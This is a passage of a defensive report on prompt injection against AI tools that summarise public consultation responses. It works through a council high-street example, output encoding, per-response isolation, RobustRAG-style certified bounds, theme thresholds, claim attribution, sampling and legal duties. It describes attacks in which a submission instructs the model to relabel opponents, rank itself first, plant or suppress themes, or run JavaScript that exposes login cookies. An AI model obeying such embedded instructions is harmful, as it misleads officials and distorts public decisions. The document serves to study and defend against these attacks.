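PromptArmor also found that output could run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, in the user's browser. In a demonstration, this exposed the cookies that kept the user logged in. Because vLex saved the chats, the code could run again whenever someone reopened one. PromptArmor's *Unpatched Ollama Vulnerabilities* describes similar fake login screens in the desktop app of Ollama, a tool for running AI models.

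Among other precautions, PromptArmor advised vLex's customers not to upload documents from unverified internet sources. A public body can't follow that advice, because almost every submission is text it can't vouch for.

#### Displaying the output as inert text

The council can instead display everything the model writes as inert text, so the browser shows the characters and never acts on them. Before putting a summary on the page, the software replaces characters with a special meaning in HTML with codes that display them as ordinary symbols. An official would then see a line of odd-looking code inside a quotation, which is also a useful warning. Web developers have long used this method, called output encoding, against attackers who put code into comment boxes.

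The software should treat Markdown the same way. Many models use this simple notation for headings, links and images, and an interface that converts it into a web page may create the active links and automatic image requests that leak data. If officials want headings and bold type, the software can add them itself from separate fields for the title, theme and summary.

Links to the original responses are worth keeping because officials need them to check the summary. The software should build each link from the response's reference number, after confirming that the response exists, and never from an address the model wrote.

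The model's output needs the same care wherever it goes next. A spreadsheet may treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, so an export should mark cells containing the output as plain text. Emails, PDFs and internal web pages can also turn text into active content, each in a different way.

Inert display stops the model's output from making the page load, run or link to anything. An official can still copy a web address from a summary into a browser, or ring a false telephone number given there.

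### What remains when the agent has no tools

In the high street example, the council's summariser has no tools or memory, and the councillors see its answer as inert text. The resident's visible instruction can still make the summariser report that most residents support the closure. A permission system can't block this, because the model is allowed to write summaries.

Developers of these defences generally accept this limit. Meta says the Rule of Two does not prevent misinformation in an agent's response, which it counts among the "lower consequence outcomes". A false summary is the main danger in a consultation, though Meta's ranking may be fair for an assistant with access to someone's bank account. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that change only text. Narisetty and colleagues list such attacks among the problems that would remain even if every out-of-band defence worked perfectly,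 and expect them to matter more as people act on more agent-written text.

Shi and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo attacks that resemble the contest for seats at the hearing. Both tried to make a travel agent choose a different, legitimate hotel. The researchers reasoned that an attacker who controls the information can simply change it, and that even a person couldn't detect this. Their reasoning holds for a hotel that lies about its facilities. It is less convincing for a command to rank one response first, because an official would recognise and ignore the command, but a model might follow it without calling any tools.

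## Limiting how much one submission can change the result

Restricting an agent's tools doesn't protect a summary that the agent is allowed to write, but the council can still limit how much any one response can change the result. One way is isolate-then-aggregate, in which the software processes each response in its own model call and ordinary code combines the outputs.

The earlier count of "for", "against" and "unclear" labels works this way, so an injection can change only the label of the response that contains it. With *N* responses, that changes any count by at most 1 and any share by at most 1/*N*. For the council's 1,000 responses, a share can change by at most 0.1 percentage points.

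### How many responses it takes to reverse the result

The table shows how many responses attackers would need to turn 620 against and 380 for into a majority for the closure.

| Design | How the attack works | Responses needed | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All responses in one prompt | One injection dictates the summary | 1 | Whatever the injection specifies |
| Batches of 50 | Each injection relabels the 31 opponents in its batch | 4 | 504 for, 496 against |
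| One response per call | Opponents' responses get the label "for" | 121 | 501 for, 499 against |
| One response per call | Attackers send extra responses in favour | 241 | 621 for, 620 against |

The figure for batches assumes that every batch has 31 opponents and 19 supporters, that each injection controls every label in its batch, and that the four injections are in different batches. If the software assigns responses to batches at random, the four injections land in different batches about 73% of the time. A few extra attackers would make success more likely.

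Getting 121 wrong labels is hard because the attackers need the model to mislabel opponents' responses, which they can't edit. An injection in the resident's own response adds nothing to the total, since the resident already counts as a supporter, and the same is true of the other 379 supporters. The attackers could circulate a template objection that contains an instruction to label it as support, but 121 opponents would have to send it. If they sent new responses instead, they would need 241, because each new response closes the gap by one, while a mislabelled objection closes it by two.

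A side that leads by *d* responses stays ahead after *m* changed labels if *d* > 2*m*, and after *m* added responses if *d* > *m*. The opponents lead by 240, so they would stay ahead after 119 changed labels or 239 added responses. On a question that splits 501 to 499, one changed label produces a tie. A council can work out this margin after any consultation.

Ordinary errors also reduce the margin, and isolation doesn't limit them. In tests that DSIT reports, Consult's labels of agreement and disagreement matched a senior policy adviser's about 85% of the time. If the council's model made mistakes at that rate on both sides, it would count about 584 against and 416 for, and another 85 objections mislabelled as support would reverse the result. If all 150 mistakes were objections counted as support, the model would report a majority for the closure without any attack.

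### What the limit assumes

The limit holds however an attacker phrases an injection, but only if the software meets these conditions:

- Each prompt contains one response, and the model remembers nothing from earlier calls.
- Officials settle the instructions, the labels and any worked examples beforehand, without copying text from the responses into them.
- The code counts each label at most once per response.
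- A failed call affects only the response that caused it.
- Nobody can have more than a known number of responses counted.

In theme mapping, a response can have several labels. An injection could add its response to all 20 themes on a list, but it would raise each theme's count by only 1.

A department can't tell from the output whether a tool meets the first condition. Consult returns a label for each response, but the software DSIT describes can put many inputs into one prompt, so the model may read 50 responses together before labelling any of them. A buyer should ask how many responses are in each prompt.

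### Certified answers from untrusted passages

The strategy comes from research on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to a question and a model uses them to write an answer. One planted passage may be enough to control the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG, which divides the passages into groups, gets an answer from each group, and combines the answers in a way that limits each group's influence.

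For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. The winner is safe if its lead exceeds the number of passages the attacker injected, and the same rule applies to added responses in a consultation. Xiang and colleagues call this robustness certifiable because they calculate the worst result that any attacker within the limit could cause, even one who knows the whole defence. Testing only known attacks can't establish that worst case. With one malicious passage out of ten, two small models were certified to answer 69% and 71% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

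Free-text answers are harder to combine because simple vote counting treats "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. RobustRAG has two methods for combining them. The first extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards those whose count is below a threshold. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages.

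On one set of short questions, a model using this method answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for the undefended system. Only 38% of its answers were certified. The defence did better against actual attacks than that figure suggests. Prompt injections succeeded 66% to 100% of the time against undefended systems, but at most 15% of the time against RobustRAG.

The second method builds the answer one token at a time. The model predicts the next token separately from each passage, and code adds up the probabilities, so no passage can add more than 1 to any token's total. The method preserves more detail than keywords do, but a council using it on 1,000 responses would need 1,000 predictions for every token of its summary.

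Both methods lose information. When one model wrote short biographies, the average score from an automated judge fell from 78.4 out of 100 to 64.8 with keywords and 71.2 with combined predictions. Larger groups can help because the model processes more text at once. In one test, groups of three passages removed a seven-point loss in accuracy but reduced the number of certified answers. With five of the ten passages corrupted, Xiang and colleagues could not certify any answers.

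A council faces the same trade-off when it chooses a batch size. If it only needs to know who is for and against, it can process responses one at a time and lose little, since most people's position is clear from their own response.

### Why later defences suit consultations less well

Several later RAG defences try to find a trustworthy majority among the passages. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) points out that RobustRAG loses information and that a majority vote over free text is hard to define. Its method gets a separate answer from each passage and uses another model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favour of passages the search engine ranked higher. The paper's main theorem assumes the attacker controls no more than a fifth of the passages.

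*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each passage changes a model's internal state and discards passages whose effect is far from the majority's. It keeps at most about half the passages. Its proof requires that honest passages outnumber poisoned ones and that the two groups affect the model in clearly different ways.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) converts many combinations of passages into points in a mathematical space and looks for the smallest region that holds more than half of them. It proves a limit on how far a given number of poisoned passages can move the combined result. But the limit is a distance between points, so it doesn't show that a sentence written from the result is true. The method is also designed mainly to defend against false text, not prompt injection.

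These methods suit questions with one right answer, where a passage that contradicts most of the others is probably wrong. In a consultation, disagreement is part of what officials want to learn about. A method that keeps the largest consistent group might keep the 620 opponents of the closure and discard the 380 supporters as attackers. An outlier filter might discard the only two residents who mention ambulance access.

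The council also has to consider all 1,000 responses it invited, so it can't rely on defences that choose which ones to read. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey, sorts RAG defences by stage: retrieval, reranking, generation and tracing an answer back to its sources. Defences at the first two stages improve the selection of passages.

### Themes need more than counting

Code can count positions only if officials know in advance which positions to count. One purpose of a consultation is to learn reasons that officials haven't considered, and the software can't have labels for those until something has read the responses. Finding themes also requires comparing responses, so processing each one in isolation isn't enough.

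The software can, however, require support for each theme after a model has proposed it. It maps every response to the proposed list in a separate call and keeps only themes that at least *T* responses mention. RobustRAG's analysis of keywords carries over directly. If attackers control *m* responses and *h* honest responses mention a theme, there are three possibilities:

- If *h* ≥ *T*, the theme stays, whatever the attackers write.
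- If *h* < *T* − *m*, the theme goes, whatever the attackers write.
- If *h* is between those values, the attackers can decide.

With a threshold of ten and four attackers, a theme that ten or more honest residents mention passes, and a theme that five or fewer mention can't. If six to nine honest residents mention a theme, the attackers can decide whether it passes.

This guarantee depends on the model mapping honest responses correctly. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports tests on 11 questions, in which the tool found most of the themes that people had assigned to each response but also added others. Average precision was 0.71, so about 29% of the themes it assigned to a typical response did not match the human mapping. If a model wrongly assigned an invented theme to 1% of the council's responses, the theme would get ten mentions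 and pass the threshold. The council could test for this by adding a few themes that nobody raised and counting their mentions.

A threshold also can't reject a misleading theme that fits many honest responses. Suppose an injection makes the model propose the theme "wants a safer, more pleasant high street". Responses from hundreds of residents on both sides would match it, and a councillor might take it as support for the closure. Officials have to catch such themes when they review the wording.

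#### Keeping free text out of the shared prompt

The software can also apply a threshold before any model proposes themes. In *CALLIOPE* (2026), a method for studying how people use AI, a model first writes a short summary and keywords for each document separately. Later stages create the categories and assign documents to them.

A council could combine this step with RobustRAG's threshold. A separate model call would extract a few short phrases from each response, code would count them, and only phrases from at least ten respondents would go to the model that drafts the themes. A group of fewer than ten attackers could not get a phrase of its own into that prompt. However, people describe the same worry differently. If eight shopkeepers write "footfall", seven write "takings" and six write "passing trade", the threshold could exclude all 21.

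#### Protecting a theme from deletion

An injection in a shared batch can also make the model leave out a genuine theme, which a threshold can't restore. The Department for Transport's tool uses several "analysts", each a separate series of model calls, to process all the responses. The software shuffles the responses for each analyst before dividing them into batches, and another series of calls merges the resulting themes. The department added this feature to improve accuracy, but it also helps protect against omitted themes.

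Suppose only one resident mentions a problem and one attacker wants to suppress it. With random batches of 50, their two responses share a batch about 4.9% of the time. If three analysts each get a new shuffle, the two responses share a batch all three times in about one case in 8,500. Reshuffling protects the resident's point only if an analyst would report it as a theme from a batch without the attacker's response, and if the merging step keeps it.

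Repeated reading also gives an injection more chances to plant a theme, because it enters three batches instead of one. A support threshold removes most invented themes, so it works well with shuffling, which protects genuine themes from deletion. Neither defence protects the merging step, where a model still reads text from every batch.

### Rare comments

A threshold of ten would remove the warning about ambulances, since only two residents raised it. They might be right, and might be the only respondents who know how ambulances reach the nearby streets. A US agency can't ignore a significant comment just because only one person made it.

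The Department for Transport reports rare themes separately as "golden insights", which are points that matter for policy even if only a few respondents made them. Across 32 questions in live use, officials approved 749 golden insights and 480 main themes. A consultation on booking driving tests averaged 25,600 responses and 64 golden insights per question.

The department also discourages officials from judging a theme's importance by how often it appears. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the responses don't represent the public, and a common theme need not influence a decision more than a rare one. In its guidance, the department prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages.

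Golden insights have no minimum support, so an attacker needs only one response to try to plant one. The tool also selects them for policy relevance, which an attacker can claim in the injected text. A council can reduce the harm by extracting rare points from each response in a separate call. An attacker can then promote their own point but can't remove anyone else's. Officials should see the respondent's own words, because they would recognise an instruction to a machine there. A limit of one rare point per respondent would stop one long letter from filling the list.

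Officials can't rely on a random sample to find rare points. The department's calculator gives a suggested sample of 120 from 5,000 responses to check for 15 themes that each appear in at least 5% of responses. If officials read a random 120 of the council's 1,000 responses, they would have a 23% chance of seeing at least one of the two comments about ambulances.

### Several models reading the same response

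The department's tool runs several model calls on each response and counts a theme only if most of them assign it. This majority vote improved accuracy in the department's tests, especially in ranking themes by frequency.

The vote in the department's tool resembles RobustRAG's but gives much less protection against injection. In RobustRAG, each vote is based on different passages, so one malicious passage can corrupt only one vote. In the department's tool, every model that votes on a response reads the same text, including any injection in it.

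Suppose three models decide by majority vote, and an injection has a 30% chance of misleading each one. If the models fail independently, the injection misleads at least two of them 21.6% of the time. If they always fail together, the chance stays at 30%. If the injection has a 70% chance against each model and they fail independently, voting raises the attacker's chance to 78.4%.

Different models are unlikely to fail independently. Yin and colleagues found that one command misled ranking models from three different developers almost every time. Version 1.0 of the department's tool used only Google's Gemini family, whose members may share more weaknesses than models from different companies. The department lists tests with malicious survey responses among its ongoing safety work, but it doesn't give results or say whether the tool maps each response in a separate prompt.

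Even if an injection misleads every model, isolation limits the damage to the labels of one response. The vote makes a successful injection less likely in some cases. A split vote can also help officials find responses that need a person's attention, but the models won't disagree if the injection misleads them all.

The tool also shows a 95% confidence interval for each theme's share, calculated by resampling the responses 1,000 times. For a view in 62% of 1,000 responses, the interval extends about 3 percentage points each way. An injection in an isolated call moves the share by 0.1 points, well within that range. An injection that relabels 31 responses in a batch of 50 moves it by 3.1 points. The department says these intervals capture sampling uncertainty, so officials shouldn't assume they account for an attack.

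### What isolation guarantees in a ranking

Scoring each response alone also limits an attack on the shortlist for the hearing. As with the pointwise ranking described earlier, attackers cannot change the order of the other responses, however many attackers there are.

An honest response loses its seat only if enough others move above it. Each attacker can put at most one response above it, so *m* attackers can displace at most *m* honest responses. With 25 seats and three attackers, only the responses that would have ranked 23rd, 24th or 25th are at risk.

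This works only if the software uses the scores as they are. If it adjusts them so that every batch has the same average, one inflated score lowers the score of every other submission in that batch. The software must also break ties in a way an attacker can't influence, so it shouldn't favour the longest or earliest submission.

The guarantee is weaker than the one for a count because it doesn't improve as more people respond. If 25 of the 1,000 respondents use successful injections, they can change the reported share of supporters by at most 2.5 percentage points, but they can take every seat at the hearing.

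### Other ways to choose who gets a seat

Each attacker can still raise their own score, so the council might rely less on the score and use criteria that someone can check. Code could reserve five seats for people who trade on the high street and five for people who live on it, and an official could confirm the addresses of those selected. An injection can't change a business register. A respondent could still lie, but the official has only a few addresses to check. However, many good reasons to hear from someone, such as an original argument, don't appear in any register.

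Other participants could vote instead. If 200 volunteers each read 25 randomly assigned responses, every response could get five ratings. An instruction to a language model has no effect on these readers, and most would mark down a response that contained one. Random assignment also makes it hard to help a friend, because each volunteer has a 2.5% chance of receiving any particular response. But volunteers may favour their own side, and with 62% of residents against the closure, its supporters could end up with few seats. Voting also takes time that some residents don't have.

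A lottery within score bands takes fewer resources. The model assigns each response to a broad band, and code draws names at random from the highest one. If that band held the same 61 responses as the earlier tie for full marks, the resident's chance of a seat would be 41%, whereas a seat would be certain if the software put the injected response first. If the band included everyone who gave a relevant reason, perhaps 400 people, the chance would fall to about 6%. Most residents could reach that band honestly, so an injection would gain them nothing.

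A wider band also gives the council less control over quality, because the best response of the 1,000 would have the same 6% chance as the others. The council could fill some seats by checked criteria and draw the rest from a wide band. This would protect particular groups without giving any seat to whoever a model scores highest.

### Many submissions from one source

Limits on each submission do little against someone who sends hundreds. One person can reverse the high-street result without any injection by sending 241 new responses in favour of the closure, and a language model can word each one differently. Ten responses can get a theme past a threshold of ten. Xiang and colleagues face the same problem and suggest combining RobustRAG with an earlier defence that reduces the number of malicious passages.

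For a council, the earlier defence is to limit how many responses it counts from each person, as with Schmitz's one contribution per citizen. Combined with isolated calls, this turns a limit on each submission's effect into a limit on each person's effect. If the council counts at most *c* responses from each person, *s* people working together can change a count by at most *c* × *s*.

Enforcing this requires an identity check. A confirmation email stops careless duplicates, but one person can open many email accounts. Checking names and addresses against the electoral register is stricter, but it excludes people who aren't on it, including many foreign residents and anyone under voting age. Commuters and delivery drivers who live elsewhere may also have a legitimate interest in the high street. A government login gives better evidence of identity but may deter someone who wants to criticise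 the council or their employer.

The council can report verified and unverified responses separately, so that nobody is excluded. If the 1,000 original respondents had confirmed their identity and the 241 new ones had not, councillors would see a split of 620 to 380 among verified responses and 621 to 620 the other way overall. That difference would give officials a reason to investigate the new responses before relying on the total. Unverified responses may still contain good arguments, such as a point about ambulances, so officials should read them too.

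Code can compare the text of responses and almost instantly find those that are identical apart from spacing and capital letters. It can find near-copies by measuring how many short runs of words two responses share. These checks catch someone who pastes the same letter 241 times, but not someone who has a model rewrite it each time. Arrival times and network addresses may also help, although many genuine responses can come from the network of one library or large employer.

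Identical submissions may come from different people, and a resident who signs a campaign's template letter has still expressed a view. Deleting the copies would discard those residents' views, but treating each copy as a separate argument would overstate how many different reasons people gave. The software can group the copies, show officials the text once, and report how many verified people sent it. It can also give each group only one seat at the hearing, so that a campaign can't fill the shortlist with the same letter.

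A residents' association raises the opposite problem if it sends one letter on behalf of its 400 members. If the council counts the letter as one response, it has the same weight as the resident who wants the street closed. Counting it as 400 gives its author a great deal of influence, and some members may disagree with the letter. The council can list organisations separately with their membership figures, but officials have to judge how much weight to give them.

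## Checking the output against the record, and human review

Limiting each response's influence does not keep false statements out of a summary. The high-street resident could drop the injected instruction and write that a council survey found 80% support for the closure, although no such survey exists. A model reading only that response would repeat the claim, and its summary of the response would be accurate. To catch this kind of content substitution, the council has to compare the summary with the responses and with its own records.

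### Linking each claim to its source

Claim-level attribution links each statement in a summary to the exact passages behind it. An official who doubts a sentence can read a few words instead of searching through 1,000 responses.

In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for a European Commission consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer protection law. A small OpenAI model separately read each web response, or each paragraph of an attached PDF. For every topic it found, it had to copy at least one supporting quotation word for word. The software collected 20,951 quotations from 4,322 submissions, and a dashboard links each quotation to its paragraph and sender.

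The researchers used code to compare the quotations with the original paragraphs, and 99.1% matched exactly or closely. The other 0.9%, or about 190 quotations, may be inventions. Software can reject unmatched quotations automatically, whatever a respondent writes to the model. It should require exact matches, because a long quotation missing the word "not" is still a close match. Bertaglia and colleagues have not yet systematically evaluated whether the topics are right.

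A list of topics with quotations is not a summary. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes CAMS, which writes summaries in five steps:

1. A model splits each document into short claims and copies the quotation that supports each one.
2. Code finds the quotation in the document and records its position. If it finds no close match, it drops the claim.
3. The software groups claims that mean the same thing and marks pairs that contradict each other.
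4. It selects claims to include, and a model turns them into sentences that end with reference numbers.
5. Another model checks that the cited passages support everything in each sentence. The software repairs or deletes sentences that fail.

Code looks up the reference numbers in a stored table, so every sentence leads to a real passage even if all the models make mistakes. Guan distinguishes this from a guarantee that the passage supports the sentence, which CAMS doesn't offer. A model may misread a passage, add the wrong name or date, merge two claims, or approve a sentence it should have rejected.

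In a test on news articles, people judged 89% of CAMS's claims fully supported and took 9 seconds to check each one, compared with 68% and 31 seconds for a system that cited longer stretches of text. At those speeds, an official could check a summary with 40 claims in 6 minutes instead of 21. CAMS costs about eight times as much to run as a single request for a summary. When Guan had the software add citations after writing instead, 11% of sentences had none.

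Guan tested CAMS only on English news, without attacks. An injection in a consultation response might get into a claim in the first step and reach the model that writes the summary. Attribution wouldn't stop this, but it would let officials trace the injection to that response.

### What a link proves

A link proves that someone wrote the passage, but not that the passage is true or typical. If the summary reported the invented survey as fact, its link would still lead to the resident's response and the quotation would still match. The software should therefore attribute such statements to the respondent, as in "one respondent cites a survey showing 80% support", so that a councillor knows to ask for the survey.

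Quotations also can't show what most residents want. The summary might cite three genuine supporters of the closure for the claim that most residents favour it, and all three links would work. Words such as "most" and "few" need to be based on a count. The council's software could choose these words using its count of separately labelled responses and reject any that the model supplied.

Officials also need to see evidence against a claim. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that shows supporting and contradicting passages side by side. In a small user study, eight participants used both kinds of evidence when revising an answer, six of them with this interface. Software can't yet find all the contradictions. In a separate test, a system called CAMS reported 61% of the known conflicts between news sources, while two other systems reported 18% and 22%.

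Officials need a list of the passages that no sentence in the summary cites, because links from the summary can't show what it leaves out. Bertaglia and colleagues' dashboard shows 4,187 submissions with at least one topic, which leaves about 135 with none. The system also records passages that its software skipped as too garbled or thin to analyse. If the high-street summary omitted ambulance access, officials could find the two comments about it in the list of uncited passages, even if the summary cited other parts of the same responses.

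### Comparing values with the official form

Software can directly check some of the facts in an application. In the Spanish study of municipal casework, some false figures in attachments got past every defence because nothing checked where a value came from. Cisneros-González and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is claim-level attribution. The second is to have software compare every figure in the summary with the official form and reject any that conflict. The third is to have software label each piece of text with the authority of its source and forbid the model to use a low-authority value where a higher-authority one exists.

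The municipal study proposes these remedies but does not test them. Guan and Bertaglia and colleagues had tested forms of attribution earlier in 2026, but without attackers.

Suppose a housing allowance has an income limit of €20,000. An applicant declares €24,000 on the form but attaches a letter giving the figure as €16,000, and the model copies the lower figure into its summary. Code that compares the summary with the form would find the conflict, however the letter was worded. The comparison is easy if the summary has a separate field for income, but much harder if the model writes only that the applicant is "comfortably within the limit", so the software should require the figure.

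The council also has to decide which source to trust more for each fact. An applicant might mistype their income on the form but attach a payslip with the right figure. If the council always used the form's figure, the mistake would remain and the applicant might lose the allowance. It would be safer to keep the form's figure but show the officer both. If the applicant gave the same false income in both places, comparing the figures would not reveal it, and the officer would need an outside record such as tax data.

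Consultation responses contain few facts of this kind, because there is no official record of what a resident thinks. Software could still check whether an organisation exists or whether the council ran a survey that a respondent cites.

### What a random sample can find

Officials can also check a random sample of responses against the model's labels. If a share *p* of the labels is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one error is:

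1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of labels are wrong, 300 checks find at least one error about 95% of the time. Rarer problems are much easier to miss, as the table shows for a consultation with 10,000 responses.

| Problem | Chance that 300 random checks find it |
| --- | --- |
| 100 wrong labels | 95% |
| 10 wrong labels | 26% |
| One injected response that distorted the whole summary | 3% |

To have a 95% chance of finding that one injected response, officials would have to read 9,500 responses. Sampling works well for estimating common errors, but an attack on a shared prompt may need only one response. Officials therefore also have to trace the summary's claims back to their sources. If a false sentence cites the injected response, they can find that response in seconds.

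Without links, officials could search for an injection by repeatedly halving the set of responses. The software would summarise two random halves separately, and officials would keep the half whose summary looked wrong and split it again. With 10,000 responses, this would isolate a single injection in at most 14 rounds. It would work only if the injection succeeded every time and officials could tell a distorted summary from an accurate one.

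Sampling is more useful when an injection changes many labels. In the high-street example, one injection relabelled 31 opponents in its batch as supporters. A random check of 300 of the council's 1,000 responses would include about nine of them, but would have only a 30% chance of including the injection itself. If 15% of labels were wrong anyway, officials would expect about 45 errors in the sample and might not notice nine more. Comparing batches would be more revealing, because a batch with 50 supporters and no opponents would stand out if the others averaged 19 supporters.

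### How reviewers checked Consult

i.AI has published evaluations in which people checked Consult's theme mapping, though neither of the two described here tested an attack. The earlier *Consult Evaluation* covers a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six reviewers divided the responses between them. They saw each response beside the themes Consult had assigned and added or removed themes where they disagreed.

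The evaluation scored agreement with F1, which combines precision (the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted) and recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult had found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If Consult assigned themes A and B to a response and the reviewer added C, precision would be 1, recall two-thirds and F1 0.8. The average F1 across responses was 0.76, and reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. In an earlier evaluation, comparing two reviewers' themes with each other gave an F1 of 0.81.

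The median review took 23 seconds. At that speed, checking 1,000 responses to one question would take more than six hours, and 100,000 would take about 640 hours. The true totals would probably be higher because some long responses took much longer.

i.AI concluded that the reviewers' changes had a negligible effect on the rankings of themes. Themes moved by about one place on average, but one moved five places on each of two questions. On another question, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277. After review, B was first with 329 and A second with 250. The same three themes remained in the top three, but a minister who asked for the most common reason would have received a different answer.

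Reviewers used the label "Other", for points missing from the list of themes, 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. Reviewers sometimes used it by mistake or to record general disapproval, but they also used it for themes the list lacked. So if an injection removed a theme before mapping began, officials couldn't rely on Consult's "Other" labels to reveal the gap.

#### The later evaluation

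A later, much larger *Consult Evaluation* covers a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on health and disability benefits, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 reviewed responses. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, and F1 was 0.816. When two people reviewed the same response, they chose identical themes 65% of the time, and their F1 against each other was 0.710. The median review took 19 seconds. Common themes moved by half a place in the ranking on average. Consult did about equally well on responses from disabled and non-disabled people.

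i.AI concluded that Consult agreed with reviewers more closely than they agreed with each other. But both reviewers started from Consult's labels. If two people edit the same draft independently, each version will often be closer to the draft than to the other version. If each leaves the draft alone 73% of the time, both will do so only about 53% of the time. The comparison therefore can't show that Consult is as good as a person working from scratch. For that, reviewers would have to label responses before seeing Consult's answers.

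The results for responses from a campaign website are a further reason for caution. When two people reviewed each response, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them, and they scored about 0.48 against each other. In a second phase, with one reviewer per response, Consult scored about 0.86. i.AI described this as an improvement in Consult's performance. Changes to the themes between phases may have helped, but the second group of reviewers may also have been more willing to accept the labels they saw.

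After the consultation closed, i.AI checked another 200 responses to each of the 17 questions, mainly to see whether themes generated before the deadline still fitted. Consult scored 0.849. This was a sensible test of overall quality, but if one response in 10,000 contained an injection, a check of 200 would have only a 2% chance of including it.

### Reading every response

Australia used AI in a consultation on regulating AI in high-risk settings, but staff still read every response. According to the OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026), staff removed identifying details, used AI to help summarise themes, and checked its output against the original submissions. They also compared the results with an analysis done without AI. Respondents could opt out of AI processing.

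The OECD entry gives no error rates or figures for time saved. It reports difficulty getting analysed data out of the software, unpredictable costs and reliance on technical specialists. The consultation appears to be the one on mandatory guardrails for AI, which received over 300 submissions, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*.

At ten minutes per submission, one person would need 50 hours to read 300 submissions and about ten years of full-time work to read 100,000. The Australian method therefore suits a consultation of modest size, or the longer and more technical submissions in a large one.

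Reading every response protects best when officials form their own view before they see the model's summary. They would recognise an injected instruction and know that most residents opposed the closure. If they read the summary first, they might skim the responses for evidence that it was right.

### Whether officials defer to the model

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. Cisneros-González and colleagues cite mixed evidence on it. Research reviews by Goddard and colleagues (2012) and Lyell and Coiera (2017) link the bias to mental workload and to answers that are hard to verify. Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024) analyse it in public administration. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's (2023) experiments on public-sector decisions do not support the assumption that officials always defer to an algorithm.

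Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also examined selective adherence, which means following a machine's advice when it fits one's existing beliefs. If officials behave this way, those who agree with a false summary might be less likely to question it than those who don't. A council could therefore have people with different views of the closure check the same summary.

Consult's reviewers changed the labels on 40% of the Scottish responses and 27% of those in the benefits consultation, but they were taking part in an evaluation, and their job was to find mistakes. The Scottish reviewers later said they should have trusted the AI's original themes more, and they wanted to stop checking every response once they had enough confidence in the mapping. Officials who have seen the tool work well for a year may check it less carefully.

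The difficulty of each check probably matters too. A reviewer can compare one short response with a few labels in seconds, but can't judge a one-page summary of 1,000 responses without further evidence. Links and counts let the reviewer check that summary in small steps. Ascher argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that agencies should also limit how much they generate to what staff have time to review.

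### What the law requires

UK public bodies have to consult fairly under the Gunning principles, four tests named after a 1985 court case. The fourth, conscientious consideration, requires decision-makers to take people's views into account. The Consultation Institute's *Consultation and Artificial Intelligence* warns that if a body relies on AI alone and the AI misses an argument that needs a response, the consultation will be unlawful. This is a training organisation's view, not a court ruling. The institute adds that AI might find every argument but misjudge how much each one matters.

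It recommends that people review the analysis and that reports link statements to the responses behind them, which would help a body show that it had considered those responses. It also advises bodies to publish how they will use AI and to let respondents opt out.

Under section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, US agencies must consider relevant comments and answer significant ones. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, doubts that a person who only reviews an AI's draft has properly engaged with the comments. She imagines HUD using DOGE's tool to draft a proposal, analyse the comments and write replies. The public might receive more detailed answers than usual, even though nobody at the agency had read the best comments in full.

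Some critics reply that officials often settle on a rule before they read any comments. Aida accepts that this may happen but thinks AI could make it worse. Officials may discover a flaw in a rule when they have to write a defence of it, and they could miss that flaw if a model writes the defence for them. Aida also wants agencies to disclose when they use AI, and perhaps their prompts and models. Publishing the prompts would help attackers prepare, as ThemeFinder's published code does.

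Ascher suggests two ways to test a comment summary without repeating all the work. An agency could run the tool on an old rulemaking and compare the result with its own earlier analysis. For a new rule, it could check the summary against a sample of comments that staff independently consider significant. Staff could use the second test to detect that an injection had suppressed a major objection, but only if they already knew about the objection.

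Ascher also recommends running a model more than once, because different answers reveal uncertainty. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence when the same injection is in the prompt every time.

Both legal duties concern arguments more than totals. One wrong label in a count of 1,000 will rarely change the decision, but a lost argument about ambulances could open the consultation or rule to challenge. A public body therefore needs to keep the original submissions, record which ones each part of the summary relies on, and give officials time to look for what is missing from the summary.

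### When a submission contains both a genuine view and an injection

If a resident's response contains both a good argument about children's safety and an instruction to count every opponent as a supporter, the council could exclude the response, have an official read it, or process it in isolation.

Excluding the submission is quick and may deter others, but it removes an argument that the council has a duty to consider. The council can decide separately whether to punish the attempt. The Connecticut court withdrew Elliott's electronic filing rights for hiding text but let his lawsuit continue. A council could likewise investigate the resident and still record their opinion, especially since the resident might have copied the instruction from a campaign template without noticing it.

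Having an official read the response by hand preserves the opinion and keeps the instruction away from the model. But the official may think less of the safety argument after seeing an attempt to rig the result. To avoid this, one official could remove the instruction and record it in a security log, and another could assess the rest without seeing the instruction. At the Scottish reviewers' median speed, checking 2,000 flagged responses would take about 13 hours. A group could therefore still burden the council by submitting thousands of such responses, though grouping identical copies would reduce the work.

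Isolated processing takes less staff time and also limits the effect of injections that nobody has flagged. At worst, the software counts the resident on the wrong side or misses the safety argument. That risk is tolerable in a large count, but not when the resident's own score decides whether they get a seat at the hearing or a grant. In those cases, an official should remove the instruction and score the rest of the response by the same criteria as everyone else's.

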